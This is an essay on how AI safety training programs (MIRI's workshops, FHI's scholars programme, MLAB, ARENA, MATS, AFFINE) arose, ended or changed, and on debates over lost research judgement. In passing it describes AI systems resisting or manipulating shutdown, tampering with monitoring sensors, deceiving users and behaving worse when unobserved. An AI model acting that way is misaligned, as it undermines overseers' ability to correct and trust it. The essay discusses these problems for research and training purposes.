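# What AI Safety Lost When Its Entry Programs Ended

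## The programs and what they passed on

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. A large part of the field is alignment, which tries to build systems whose goals and behavior match what people intend. Because few universities taught AI safety for most of its short history, many researchers came to it through entry programs, which are workshops, camps, fellowships and courses lasting from a few days to two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started paying the expenses of local study groups in 2014 and held its first summer program in 2015. Several early programs have since closed, and others have new organizers or teach different things. People in the field disagree about what newcomers can no longer learn as a result.

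### Three kinds of research

The kind of research a program prepares people for matters a great deal. Empirical researchers learn about AI systems mainly by running experiments on trained models. A typical question is whether a language model behaves worse when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is watching. A researcher can run the model with and without such hints and count how often it misbehaves in each case. Conceptual researchers frame problems and propose approaches mainly through argument and mathematics. For instance, if developers reward a system for good behavior during training, a conceptual researcher might ask which goals other than the intended one would have earned the same rewards. Experiments can help answer that question, but somebody first has to work out what to look for.

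Agent foundations is the most mathematical part of conceptual research. Researchers study what agency, goals and reasoning are, hoping to find a firm basis for aligning very capable AI. One question is whether anyone can precisely define an agent that pursues a goal competently and still lets people correct it or switch it off.

Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group called Dovetail, places agent foundations research somewhere between mathematics and science. Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that he is trying to understand something in the real world, but that he spends his days reading mathematics, formulating theorems and trying to prove them, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he cares about do not exist yet, building one to study would be dangerous, and in his view current models do not show the phenomenon. He compares the work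 to the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had the right concept of a computing machine, they could prove a great deal about such machines before anyone had built a modern one.

A long reply under the essay disputes nearly all of this. The commenter argues that humans and current language models are both agents to some degree and both easy to observe, so a theory that explains nothing about either gives little reason to trust it about future systems. The commenter adds that computation may have been a lucky case, since most intuitive ideas have no neat formal definition. Another reader lists concepts that came from thought and mathematics first, including information theory, and the commenter replies that experiments later sorted the good ones from the bad. The objection seems strong against the claim that experiments have no bearing on the subject, but weaker against the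 claim that someone must find the concepts before anyone can test them.

The dispute matters for training because experiments on a model can reveal some of a newcomer's mistakes, while newcomers in agent foundations rely on proofs and colleagues for correction. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so researchers have to judge whether the theorem is relevant to dangerous AI. Altair mentions checking his own thinking by talking to other researchers.

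### Tacit knowledge and research taste

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people show in practice but have not fully put into words. It differs from what a reading list can include, such as the definition that a system is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Anyone can learn that definition in a minute. Now suppose a newcomer proposes to make a system corrigible by rewarding it whenever it shuts down on command.

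An experienced researcher will probably see the trouble at once. If the reward for shutting down, *S*, is greater than the value the system expects from carrying on with its task, *V*, the system has a reason to get its own off-switch pressed, perhaps by alarming its operators. If *S* is smaller, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Adjusting *S* so that it always equals *V* makes the system indifferent to shutdown, but it then has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one into any new system it builds.

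Newcomers can read about that failure once somebody has written it down, but an experienced researcher's ability to find the corresponding flaw in a proposal nobody has written about yet remains tacit.

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before results are in. In the same example, a researcher would use it to judge whether the off-switch problem deserves a year of work and whether rewards are the right place to attack it. Someone who spots flaws quickly can still have poor taste and spend years on elegant questions that lead nowhere.

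### The main programs

MIRI ran its summer program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth edition as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers, with an overview of CFAR's material, a broad grounding in MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research alongside MIRI staff. The organizers wanted participants to get better at finding good questions and noticing which approaches looked promising, skills close to research taste. They also aimed the program at people interested in embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

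The same two organizations held shorter and more frequent workshops for programmers, about nine a year from February 2018, with about fifteen participants each. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes workshops that mixed CFAR-style material with sessions on forecasting, different people's views of where the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. The organizers recruited largely from communities whose style of thinking they liked, such as functional programmers.

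MIRI's third entry route, the MIRIx groups, took much less of its staff's time. MIRI (2014) offered to fund suitable people who wanted to organize their own workshops, which could range from friends reading papers over snacks to several days of work on one problem. MIRI wanted more people to think about the subject, and it also hoped to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or to hire. It lists fifteen groups, from Canberra to Zagreb. MIRI (2019) published a field guide for the groups in March 2019, with advice for anyone else who wanted to get into alignment research.

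The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford took a slower approach. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that job applicants often seemed too attached to narrow topics and too little interested in linking their work to anyone else's. The institute responded with a two-year Research Scholars Programme, and its launch notice offered around six salaried posts with plenty of freedom to explore. AI safety was only one of the subjects. By August 2020 the program had taken 19 scholars, according to its project manager in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), and was recruiting a third cohort for the following year. (The institute called the spring 2021 intake the second cohort, but the first two rounds had admitted nine and ten people, so "third" looks right.) From 2020 the university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising,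 and many of the junior researchers eventually left.

Bootcamps in machine-learning engineering came later and had a narrower purpose. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure planned three weeks of intensive teaching for about 20 people (*Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, 2021). Twenty-eight came, according to *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* (Redwood Research, 2022), which advertised about 40 places for August 2022. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, does similar work in London. Its second run shared offices with a mentoring program then called SERI MATS, and the organizers hoped this would help participants compare research agendas (*AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, 2023).

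SERI MATS began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) announced its second round. The program places each trainee in a stream, the group that works under one mentor or on one topic. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings in researchers from other sciences.

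Refine, Dovetail and AFFINE aim to train conceptual researchers in particular. AFFINE is the newest. *Applications open for the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* (2026) offered 30 places for a month of study, debate and peer teaching in the Czech countryside, and did not ask for new research.

The table lists the programs roughly in order of their first run.

| Program | Host | Years | Length | Main content | What became of it |
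|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRIx groups | Local organizers, with MIRI's money | 2014 to 2024 | An evening to several days | Reading and discussing MIRI's papers | Closed |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | MIRI and CFAR | 2015 to 2019 | Two to three weeks | Reasoning skills, alignment theory, research practice | Closed; last known edition 9–24 August 2019 |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | MIRI and CFAR | 2018 to early 2020 | Four or five days | Reasoning skills and AI risk | Closed; MIRI had no plans for more as of 2023 |
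| AI Safety Camp | Independent organizers | From 2018 | Short camps at first, later months of part-time work | Team research projects | Continued, mostly online |
| Research Scholars Programme | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | From 2018; last known intake planned for spring 2021 | Two years | Self-directed research on large questions | Closed; the institute itself shut on 16 April 2024 |
| SERI MATS, now MATS | Stanford initiative, then independent | From 2021–22 | Two to three months | Research under a mentor | Renamed and independent; a different mix of topics |
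| MLAB | Redwood, the first time with Lightcone | January and August 2022 | Three weeks | Machine-learning engineering | Closed; other bootcamps reused the curriculum |
| PIBBSS | Independent organizers | From 2022 | About three months | Ideas from other sciences applied to alignment | Organization renamed Principles of Intelligence |
| Refine | Conjecture, a London AI company | 2022 | Three months | New conceptual approaches | Closed after one cohort |
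| ARENA | Independent team, London | Second run May 2023; ninth scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026 | Four to six weeks | Machine-learning engineering for safety | Running, with new staff and content |
| Dovetail | Altair's research group | From 2024 | A few months | Agent foundations | Active in 2025 |
| AFFINE | Independent organizers, Czechia | 28 April to 28 May 2026 | One month | Alignment theory through peer teaching | Second seminar planned, possibly for late 2026 |

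### How to tell what survived

The last column mixes three different outcomes. Some programs closed, some were renamed or moved, as MATS was when it left Stanford's initiative, and others still run under the old name with different content. AFFINE and Dovetail are too new to classify this way. They are relevant here mostly as possible successor programs, meaning later programs that took over an earlier one's staff, materials, mentors or function.

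Whether a program closed is by itself a poor guide to what people lost. MLAB closed, but students were working through versions of its exercises the following year. ARENA continued, but *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* (2024) records a new team, a new week on testing language models, and a rotating group of teaching assistants in place of Callum McDougall, who had assisted throughout the previous run. Anyone who had valued McDougall's teaching would have lost something, even though the number of participants rose from 11 to 33.

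So the comparison must also cover what carried each program's knowledge forward. The four carriers to look for in each case are written materials, mentors, alumni, and standards for selecting people.

Written materials are the easiest to trace. *ARENA 2.0 Impact Report* (2023) says that ARENA's organizers built their curriculum from MLAB's, from a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and from feedback on their own first run. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub also drew on MLAB for a two-week course, which it advertised in *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*. This is good evidence because the later teachers name what they used. A document that stays online is much weaker evidence. MIRI still recommends its field guide on the page announcing the end of MIRIx, but that doesn't show how many groups use the guide.

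For mentors, the test is whether the same people teach again. *AFFINE* (2026), the AFFINE organizers' retrospective, lists among the program's mentors Vanessa Kosoy, one of the contacts on MIRI's list of MIRIx groups, and Abram Demski, long a researcher at MIRI. Their participation links programs that have no formal connection, but the link is weak if a mentor gives only one remote talk, as Demski did on how optimizing a measure can go wrong, when the earlier program had offered days of joint work.

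Alumni careers are harder to interpret, because former trainees pass knowledge on only if they do related research, teach, or choose the next intake. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the first ten scholars to leave. Chris van Merwijk joined the institute's AI safety team and Max Daniel became a project manager for the scholars' program, while others went to biosecurity, security policy, a master's degree in economics and a new research organization. These were successful careers, but only some of the scholars were in a position to pass on what the program had taught about AI safety. Alumni of other programs went on to further training. Some ARENA graduates later became MATS scholars, according to *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* (2026).

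Programs leave less evidence of their selection standards than of anything else they pass on. The Oxford program admitted about 6 percent of applicants in its first round and 4 percent in its second, but those rates don't show why the selectors chose the people they did. A successor can copy a curriculum and still admit a different sort of person. AFFINE's organizers were unusually open about their standards, saying they would pick people for a possible year-long fellowship partly by how well they had helped others learn. Most programs publish the application form and deadline but not their reasons for choosing people. Where no record of a standard survives, it may have been lost, or it may have moved with the selectors who used it.

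## The view that the field lost something important

People who think AI safety lost something tend to start from the problems that newcomers now choose. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has trained newcomers in MATS, set out the argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. For years he had hoped that the field would settle on shared concepts and methods and then speed up, and by then he had more or less given up. He thinks most researchers are streetlighting, his term for choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on, whether or not they matter most. (The word comes from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park.)

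Wentworth takes that claim as given. He links to other writing that defends it, apologizes to the researchers he is insulting, and spends the post explaining how the field got this way. The post is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks current research does address the important problems. His explanation is still worth reading because the process he describes could happen in any field.

### How hard problems lose people

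Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Both join MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a short grant. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking it. Bob picks debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find errors. After a few months, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on solving it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results. Wentworth doesn't think they are relevant to anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but Bob feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

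Alice might instead have kept going until she burned out or her funders noticed that she had produced nothing, and either would have made her stop. Funders can easily see whether someone has results but can hardly measure whether those results matter, so they reward people for having results.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this compounds. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second get renewed funding. After one year, 10 people are still working on hard problems and 30 on easy ones. After two years, the numbers are 2 and 18. The result doesn't depend on the value of the work, so it would be the same if the easy problems were the right ones, which Wentworth allows is possible.

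The 20 percent depends partly on how soon researchers are asked for results. The Oxford scholars had two years of salary before they needed another job, while a trainee in a three-month program may be applying for another grant almost immediately. AFFINE's organizers criticize output-driven programs for similar reasons.

One commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* rejected the example, arguing that the known theoretical objections don't rule out either ELK or debate and that people too often stop at the first apparent obstacle. If the commenter is right, Alice gave up too early and a program should have taught her to be more like Bob.

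Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in much the same way. He describes a lab head who wants a safety strategy and also wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. One adviser's view implies that racing is incompatible with safety. The lab head instead officially adopts another adviser's view, which could be read generously as sometimes permitting racing.

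### Flinching away

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, because newcomers also drift toward easier problems before any funder has judged them. In his example, Carol starts on ELK and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In extreme cases nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so researchers couldn't fix the failure and try again. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all. Wentworth considers this the first time she thinks about the real difficulty. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

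She chooses the easier work first and finds reasons for it afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it, say that an easier version still helps a little, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder version later. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether the easier work helps, because her friends treat it as useful. Arguing her out of one reason does little good, since she will soon find another.

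This account is hard to test, because a researcher making a good decision could give any of the same reasons. Scientists often solve simplified versions of problems. Wentworth's closest thing to an experiment is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. They apparently invented false constraints very reliably. But unlike those levels, which were designed to be solvable, ELK is not known to have a solution.

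The other evidence is anecdotal. One reader asked whether flinching really happens, since people in the field win respect by pointing out new difficulties. Someone replied that five years earlier researchers had more or less admitted it, saying that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. Another commenter, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how many had turned away from something harder.

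### Recruitment, and the limits of training

Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. He believed that new alignment researchers came mainly through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He writes that club members are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities, and that they lack the skills to see a way into the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't care about the credential and has only an undergraduate degree himself. In a comment he explains that he mainly means the large amount of applied mathematics that physicists know. People usually start making progress by noticing that part of the problem resembles something they know, and then borrowing the tools that work there.

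Readers disputed Wentworth's factual claims. One reply, written from MATS's perspective, said that undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of its scholars over the last four or so rounds. It ranked student groups sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, the forum LessWrong and the careers organization 80,000 Hours. A later reviewer, who scored the post minus four, listed the technical background of MATS scholars among the things Wentworth had verifiably got wrong.

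MATS's figures mostly support the reviewers. In May 2023 MATS described its median scholar as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and said 10 percent of its scholars were undergraduates. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that 30 percent of the 60 scholars in summer 2023 were students of any kind and 13 percent already had a PhD. MATS reports that 48 percent of the following winter's 63 scholars were studying for a degree and 10 percent had a PhD.

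So the typical MATS scholar was no longer an undergraduate by the time of the program. Some may have first heard of AI safety in a student club years earlier, and a question about how they found MATS could easily miss that. The figures are weaker evidence against Wentworth's claim about skill. Few scholars had doctorates, and he doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives people as much general technical skill as one in physics. He seems to have been wrong about who enters the field, or at least its largest mentoring program, but he could still be right that most of them lack the mathematics.

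Wentworth is equally doubtful about training people who lack the technical background. He had tried, and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". If he is right, the case for any short program is weaker, and MIRI's summer program and workshops were far too short to give anyone the background they needed. At most they could have found people who already had it and shown them where to use it, which would fit MIRI's preference for mathematicians and programmers. The field would then have lost mostly a way of finding such people, and a good recruiter of physicists might replace that without reviving any program. Wentworth would also want those physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encouraged one another's work on the core problems.

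### The same few bad ideas

Two years earlier he had been more hopeful. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), posted as johnswentworth, he answered people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research. They compared it to venture capital, where investors back many unlikely companies because a few will succeed spectacularly. Wentworth replied that this works when the bets are independent, but most newcomers have the same handful of ideas. He guessed that about 75 percent of those from machine learning first suggest some way of training an AI to help align AI. More theoretical people tend to reinvent methods for inferring human goals from human behavior, and his own first bad idea was one of these.

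Wentworth estimated, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He thought they could go much faster by looking for holes in their own plans. He had just spent the summer training about a dozen people in MATS, where teams argued over one another's proposals and most trainees changed direction several times. They also spent two days learning to predict his objections and a third day learning to predict those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective" impression was that the program saved the median participant about three years.

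One reader asked why flawed first ideas were a reason to withhold money, since people who can work full time presumably improve faster. Wentworth answered that he wanted a different sort of funding, aimed at getting newcomers past those first ideas. Funders were paying for research and counting on newcomers to mature as a side effect. This may be his best argument for the older kind of entry program. On his account, a trainee who spends a summer discarding four proposals has used the time well, even with nothing to publish.

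Others doubted that the process teaches the right thing. The commenter evhub thought each idea was an entire research topic that would take real work to turn into a proposal, not a bad idea. Radford Neal worried that the experienced researcher's objection is sometimes mistaken. He argued that a newcomer used to accepting a mentor's dismissals won't find the flaw, but might question the same dismissal more freely if it appeared in a paper. Wentworth said that for this reason he gave trainees little feedback on the ideas themselves, and that such exercises work best among peers. Jan Kulveit suspected that too many people had already trained a mental model of Yudkowsky, which pushed them to think in a crude version of his concepts. If he is right, some of what experienced researchers passed on did harm.

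Wentworth's two views on training are compatible, since learning to discard weak proposals is different from knowing enough mathematics to find a strong one. But saving three years in one summer is a remarkable result, and he judged it by how good the trainees' project ideas seemed to him at the time. He did not explain in 2024 what had made him more pessimistic.

### Problems that are hard to state

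Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is even more pessimistic about what a program can teach. He spent about a decade on the central problem of alignment and has mentored others, with what he calls unknown success. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), he tells readers he would rather they didn't try, because stopping research on more capable AI matters more. He also warns that he offers his advice without evidence.

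Much of Benson-Tilsen's advice to newcomers concerns deference. They already rely on other people's answers to many important questions, often without noticing, and he wants them to notice where they do this and gradually start doubting those answers. The most dangerous cases are background assumptions that determine what someone investigates, because a researcher can build years of work on one before examining it. He still wants newcomers to study what others have learned. Asking "what even is alignment?" can be an easy way to look independent while ignoring a lesson someone is trying to teach.

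He also thinks the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that they are hard to state and it is hard to show others why they matter. Researchers who choose them can expect less money, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. He suggests also doing some work that is more legible, and says there is no shame in deciding that the sacrifice is too great. He objects to taking an easier job and pretending that it addresses the hard part.

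An exchange under Wentworth's post shows how this might affect one person. A physics PhD student, much like the recruits Wentworth hoped for, wondered how to find out whether they had anything to contribute and feared that MATS would lead them into streetlight research. Others recommended MATS anyway, as a way to meet peers and hear the arguments for different directions. Benson-Tilsen thought it would use up the student's motivation and pressure them to do legible work, and would rather have given them $30,000 a year to think from scratch. A defender of MATS disagreed about the value of mentors and critical peers, but agreed that scholars shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and hoped to find some of them one or two years of unconditional funding.

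Benson-Tilsen advises newcomers to practice with a game in which one side proposes a design for safe AGI and the other looks for the reason it must fail. They should play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, mostly with complete designs, because someone who works on a single component can push the difficulty into another part of the system without noticing. After each failure, they should guess at a general rule that any workable design must satisfy, then look for a counterexample.

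He argues that reading can't replace practice: "You cannot read the understanding that you need." He advises mentors to keep their guidance abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a pupil to try more varied attempts rather than where to put a foot. If he is right, people learn very little of what matters from written materials, and even a good mentor teaches it mostly by making them practice.

### What would have to be true

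Both men are writing about the whole field, and neither traces its troubles to the closing of particular programs. To get from their arguments to the conclusion that the closures did serious damage, four things have to be true:

- Some researchers had good judgement about hard conceptual problems.
- The programs passed it on to newcomers.
- Nothing replaced those programs.
- The field needs that judgement.

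Even sympathizers question how good the judgement was. In the comments on his advice, Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He says most current research is like making nicer sketches of the moon, while most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He knows of no approach that would get there within 50 years. A commenter whom MIRI once supported credits it with important progress in agent foundations but describes an echo chamber that paid too little attention to earlier research. Still, someone who can reliably explain why a new off-switch proposal fails has useful judgement, even if they have no solution of their own.

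There is less evidence that programs passed it on. One piece is Wentworth's impression of a dozen trainees. Another is a survey by MATS, in which 72 percent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers. Those ratings don't show whether alumni came away choosing better problems, and MATS is still running.

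As for replacements, one reader complained that BlueDot, which runs a widely used introductory course, had dropped its agent foundations module entirely. But ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth admires, gave theorists a new place to meet, and Dovetail and AFFINE began after MIRI's workshops had stopped. The commenter whom MIRI had supported thinks that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that all work of this kind was doomed. If so, the programs may not have been decisive, since keeping a summer program open would have done little to change those people's minds.

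Whether the field needs this judgement depends on how much experiments can achieve without it. Some people argue that ideas are less scarce than researchers who can carry them out. Wentworth makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. He says it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he thinks remains.

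People who accept all four claims may still disagree about whether fewer people do this work, whether the work has got worse, or both. The story of Alice and Bob supports only the first complaint, since it gives no reason to think that people who stay with hard problems do poor work on them. Flinching could make the work worse, because a researcher can keep calling a project conceptual while avoiding the difficult part. Counts of mentors or trainees by topic can help assess the first complaint, but somebody has to read and judge the research to assess the second.

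Even the counts can mislead, because the same share can mean very different numbers of people. In the invented example, 2 of the 20 people left after two years were working on hard problems. If 1,000 newcomers had started instead of 100, 20 of 200 would have been, the same share but ten times as many people. The reviewer who scored Wentworth's post at minus four pointed out that the field, including many agent foundations approaches, grows every year. Wentworth's complaint is mostly about the share, but someone who fears that nobody will be left to find the flaw in the next off-switch proposal should worry more about how many people work on hard problems and how good they are.

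## The view that little was lost or that the change was right

People who worry less about the closures give three reasons, often together. Some say later programs do whatever was useful in the earlier ones. Others say the field once needed people who could think up approaches and now needs people who can run experiments. The harshest critics say the older theory had too little to do with the AI systems companies were building, so newcomers are better off without it. The reasons are independent. If the old theory was worthless, it hardly matters whether a successor still teaches it. Someone can also think MIRI's workshops were excellent in their day and still believe the field now needs engineers.

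### What successors would have to replace

Defenders of MATS come closest to arguing that successor programs have replaced the ones that ended. One of them described the purpose of such programs as finding people who are not yet AI safety researchers and giving them a place to become researchers. The field has gained by that standard, since MATS's summer 2023 round and the winter round that followed together took nearly as many people as MIRI's workshops for programmers had room for in a year, and kept them for months instead of days.

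A MATS staff member also wrote that the program's scholars were improving, with consistent rises in mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test. The staff member was very confident that MATS was getting better at finding and training researchers, mostly Iterators, its term for people who run experiments within existing research directions.

Skeptics doubted that these figures measure the right thing. One guessed that ratings had gone up because the mix of mentors had changed, and asked whether MATS had broken the ratings down by mentor. MATS's low acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that MATS chooses from a stronger pool or that more people want the program on their CV.

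In November 2025 a former scholar who had attended two rounds of MATS, 4.0 and 8.0, said the earlier round had more very incompetent people, but also a few who were more impressive than almost anyone in the later one. Participants had to take an online course on the basics of AI safety before 4.0, but not before 8.0. The former scholar quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, as saying that half the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The former scholar thought this was somewhat true, but that most people in 8.0 were very concerned about the risk. In an informal poll, a significant minority seemed to have preordered Yudkowsky's new book on the danger.

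This is one person's memory of two summers, so it can't outweigh MATS's figures. But another commenter suggested that the memory and the figures could both be right, because early rounds selected people who had sought out an obscure field and later rounds selected for coding skill. The early scholars may have been slightly worse on average and much more varied.

Suppose early scholars' research scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and later scholars' scores average 55 with a standard deviation of 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 early scholars score above 80, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 later scholars do. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, a program could raise every average it publishes and still contribute less. The commenter called this idea about 80 percent armchair reasoning, and nobody has published the scores that would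 test it.

The case that a successor took over is strong for MLAB, because of ARENA, but much weaker for MIRI's summer program. MIRI's organizers were trying to teach participants, among other things, to notice which approaches look promising. MATS could train ten times as many people without teaching any of them to do that.

### Ideas and the people to carry them out

The former scholar also made the bolder claim that someone with a deep understanding of AI safety and no technical skill is worth more to the field than someone with technical skill and no deep understanding. The scholar thought applicants should answer some basic questions without the internet or a language model, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful behavior, might start to seek power.

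A researcher disagreed in the comments. The field may once have needed people who could weigh Yudkowsky's ideas about alignment against those of Paul Christiano, another influential alignment theorist. But by 2025, the researcher wrote, "most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can execute." Good experiments now require complex training setups, so newcomers need more engineering skill. The researcher added that people with no technical skill are unlikely to judge ideas realistically, and that someone can build excellent tools for alignment research without believing that AI threatens humanity.

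Others thought this was weak evidence that the field's needs had changed. Senior researchers have long had more ideas than time, and one person pointed out in reply that Evan Hubinger had published a list of spare project ideas more than three years earlier. A surplus of ideas also doesn't mean that mentors have the right ones. If they all propose similar projects based on similar beliefs, a newcomer who understands the subject might do more good by working on something else.

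The commenter had seen this happen in MATS 5.0, where between a third and a half of the projects were in a single branch of interpretability. The commenter thought the field would be in a meaningfully worse state if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that area without teaching them to judge its usefulness. MATS did move away from it afterwards, which is encouraging, though the commenter didn't know what had prompted the move.

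Someone else asked what the researcher meant by a good idea. As far as this commenter could tell, nobody had an idea likely to solve alignment, which suggests that good ideas are scarce.

I think the two sides mostly mean different things by "good". A mentor might have ten experiments that are well worth running and too few people to run them. But none of those experiments would make a superhuman system safe, so the field would still lack a solution. Hiring ten engineers would produce ten useful results and might also lead to a better idea, but the mentor can't count on that.

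Employers' preferences don't resolve this, because employers mostly want help with the plans they already have. In a 2024 study for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues found that small safety organizations wanted Iterators and had very little demand for more Connectors, people who create new research directions. Most of these organizations had grown up around one Connector's idea. All of them might consider a newcomer with a rival idea useless, even if the field badly needed that idea.

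A commenter in another discussion of MATS worried that training programs could strengthen the pull toward quick, visible results that Wentworth described. Once funders favor an area, it soon has the most jobs and the most concrete proposals for further work, and its researchers would sincerely say they need more people. A training program that simply met their demand would make the imbalance worse.

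The researcher who started the argument about execution conceded part of it. The researcher had first argued that MATS should defer almost completely to mentors, because they largely decide which scholars they want and increasingly want to run experiments. Critics replied that MATS has little control over what scholars do afterwards, and that it would be bad if scholars did good safety research and then went to work on making OpenAI's models more powerful. The researcher agreed, and later accepted that mentors may care mainly about finishing the current project, so MATS might also need to select people for what they would do in the long run. By the researcher's estimate, MATS had a hundred applications for every place, so it could probably do this without giving up much technical skill.

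So the case for execution is strong only if the field is currently working on roughly the right projects. It may also not hold for long. The former scholar argued that AI systems could already do much of the implementation, which would make judgement about what to implement more valuable.

### Theory and the machines people built

If the third argument is right, the loss was small even if every successor failed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes an early version of this argument when discussing Christiano, who had moved from leading OpenAI's alignment team to looking for mathematical foundations. Almost all progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition. The essay predicted that people would align these systems in much the same way.

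A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post argued that much of the work on alignment might look shallow now and still turn out to matter. The commenter compared it to neural networks, which some older researchers in language processing and computer vision insisted for years were missing the essence of the problem. Those researchers said that the networks learned syntax but not meaning, or had no model of the world, so making them bigger was no progress toward real intelligence. The weaknesses were real, but the commenter thought the researchers were wrong to assume that a method with such weaknesses couldn't be a step forward.

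The commenter agreed with Wentworth that most alignment research on current kinds of systems is streetlighting. But the commenter guessed that at least 90 percent of the papers at a big machine-learning conference are useless for building AGI, and said AI has still advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that in alignment the worthless work is also the work that spreads best. He wanted to know whether a result would still be relevant after researchers had changed many other things to solve the rest of the problem. The commenter answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with scale.

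The comparison is a good answer to anyone who dismisses experimental work because it doesn't attack the central problem directly, but it's less good as a prediction. Language researchers could find out fairly easily that they had been wrong by testing how well each new model translated or answered questions. Wentworth worries mainly about failures that nobody would detect in time, and researchers may learn little about those from success on today's models.

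The commenter sunwillrise, who described themself as an outsider to the field, attacked the theories more directly. They listed Kosoy's work, Wentworth's, Altair's and others, and objected that none of it seemed to change when it became clear that powerful AI was coming from large language models trained further by reinforcement learning. A theory that would look the same whatever the architecture, training data or algorithm probably leaves out something that matters. For every simplified mathematical model that captures a real system, there are vastly more that look similar and fail, and sunwillrise thought only contact with real systems could tell them apart. They also questioned Wentworth's faith in physicists, who do well partly because they can test their theories, and who still argue over string theory, where they mostly can't. (sunwillrise admitted to not fully endorsing all of this,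 and called the framing a bit unfair.)

One reply defended Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to summarize the world using the same concepts. An interpretability researcher checking whether a model is deceiving its users might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model processes deception, but the same pattern could appear when the model is only processing a story about a dishonest character. Telling these cases apart requires a clearer account of what deception is. The reply added that Wentworth doubted that language models would lead to AGI, so it made sense for him to avoid work that would be useful only if they did. That second argument gets weaker as language models improve.

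The two sides can also disagree about what an experiment has shown. One of Wentworth's proposals was to find the part of an AI system that searches for ways to reach its goal and give it a better goal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had argued that powerful models probably wouldn't contain such a part, because searching takes far more computation than following rules of thumb. After OpenAI introduced its o-series, models that reason at length before answering, a commenter called Shah's argument ironic in retrospect. Shah stood by it, saying that he had always expected models to do better with more time to think, and that this doesn't mean they contain an explicit goal that someone could replace.

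The critics may be right that the theories were too remote, and MIRI's own leaders did lose hope in agent foundations. But some of what the programs taught doesn't depend on a particular theory. Rewarding a system for shutting down has the same flaw whether the system is a language model or something nobody has invented yet, and someone who learned to spot such flaws from an obsolete theory can still spot them.

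### Why people work on easier problems

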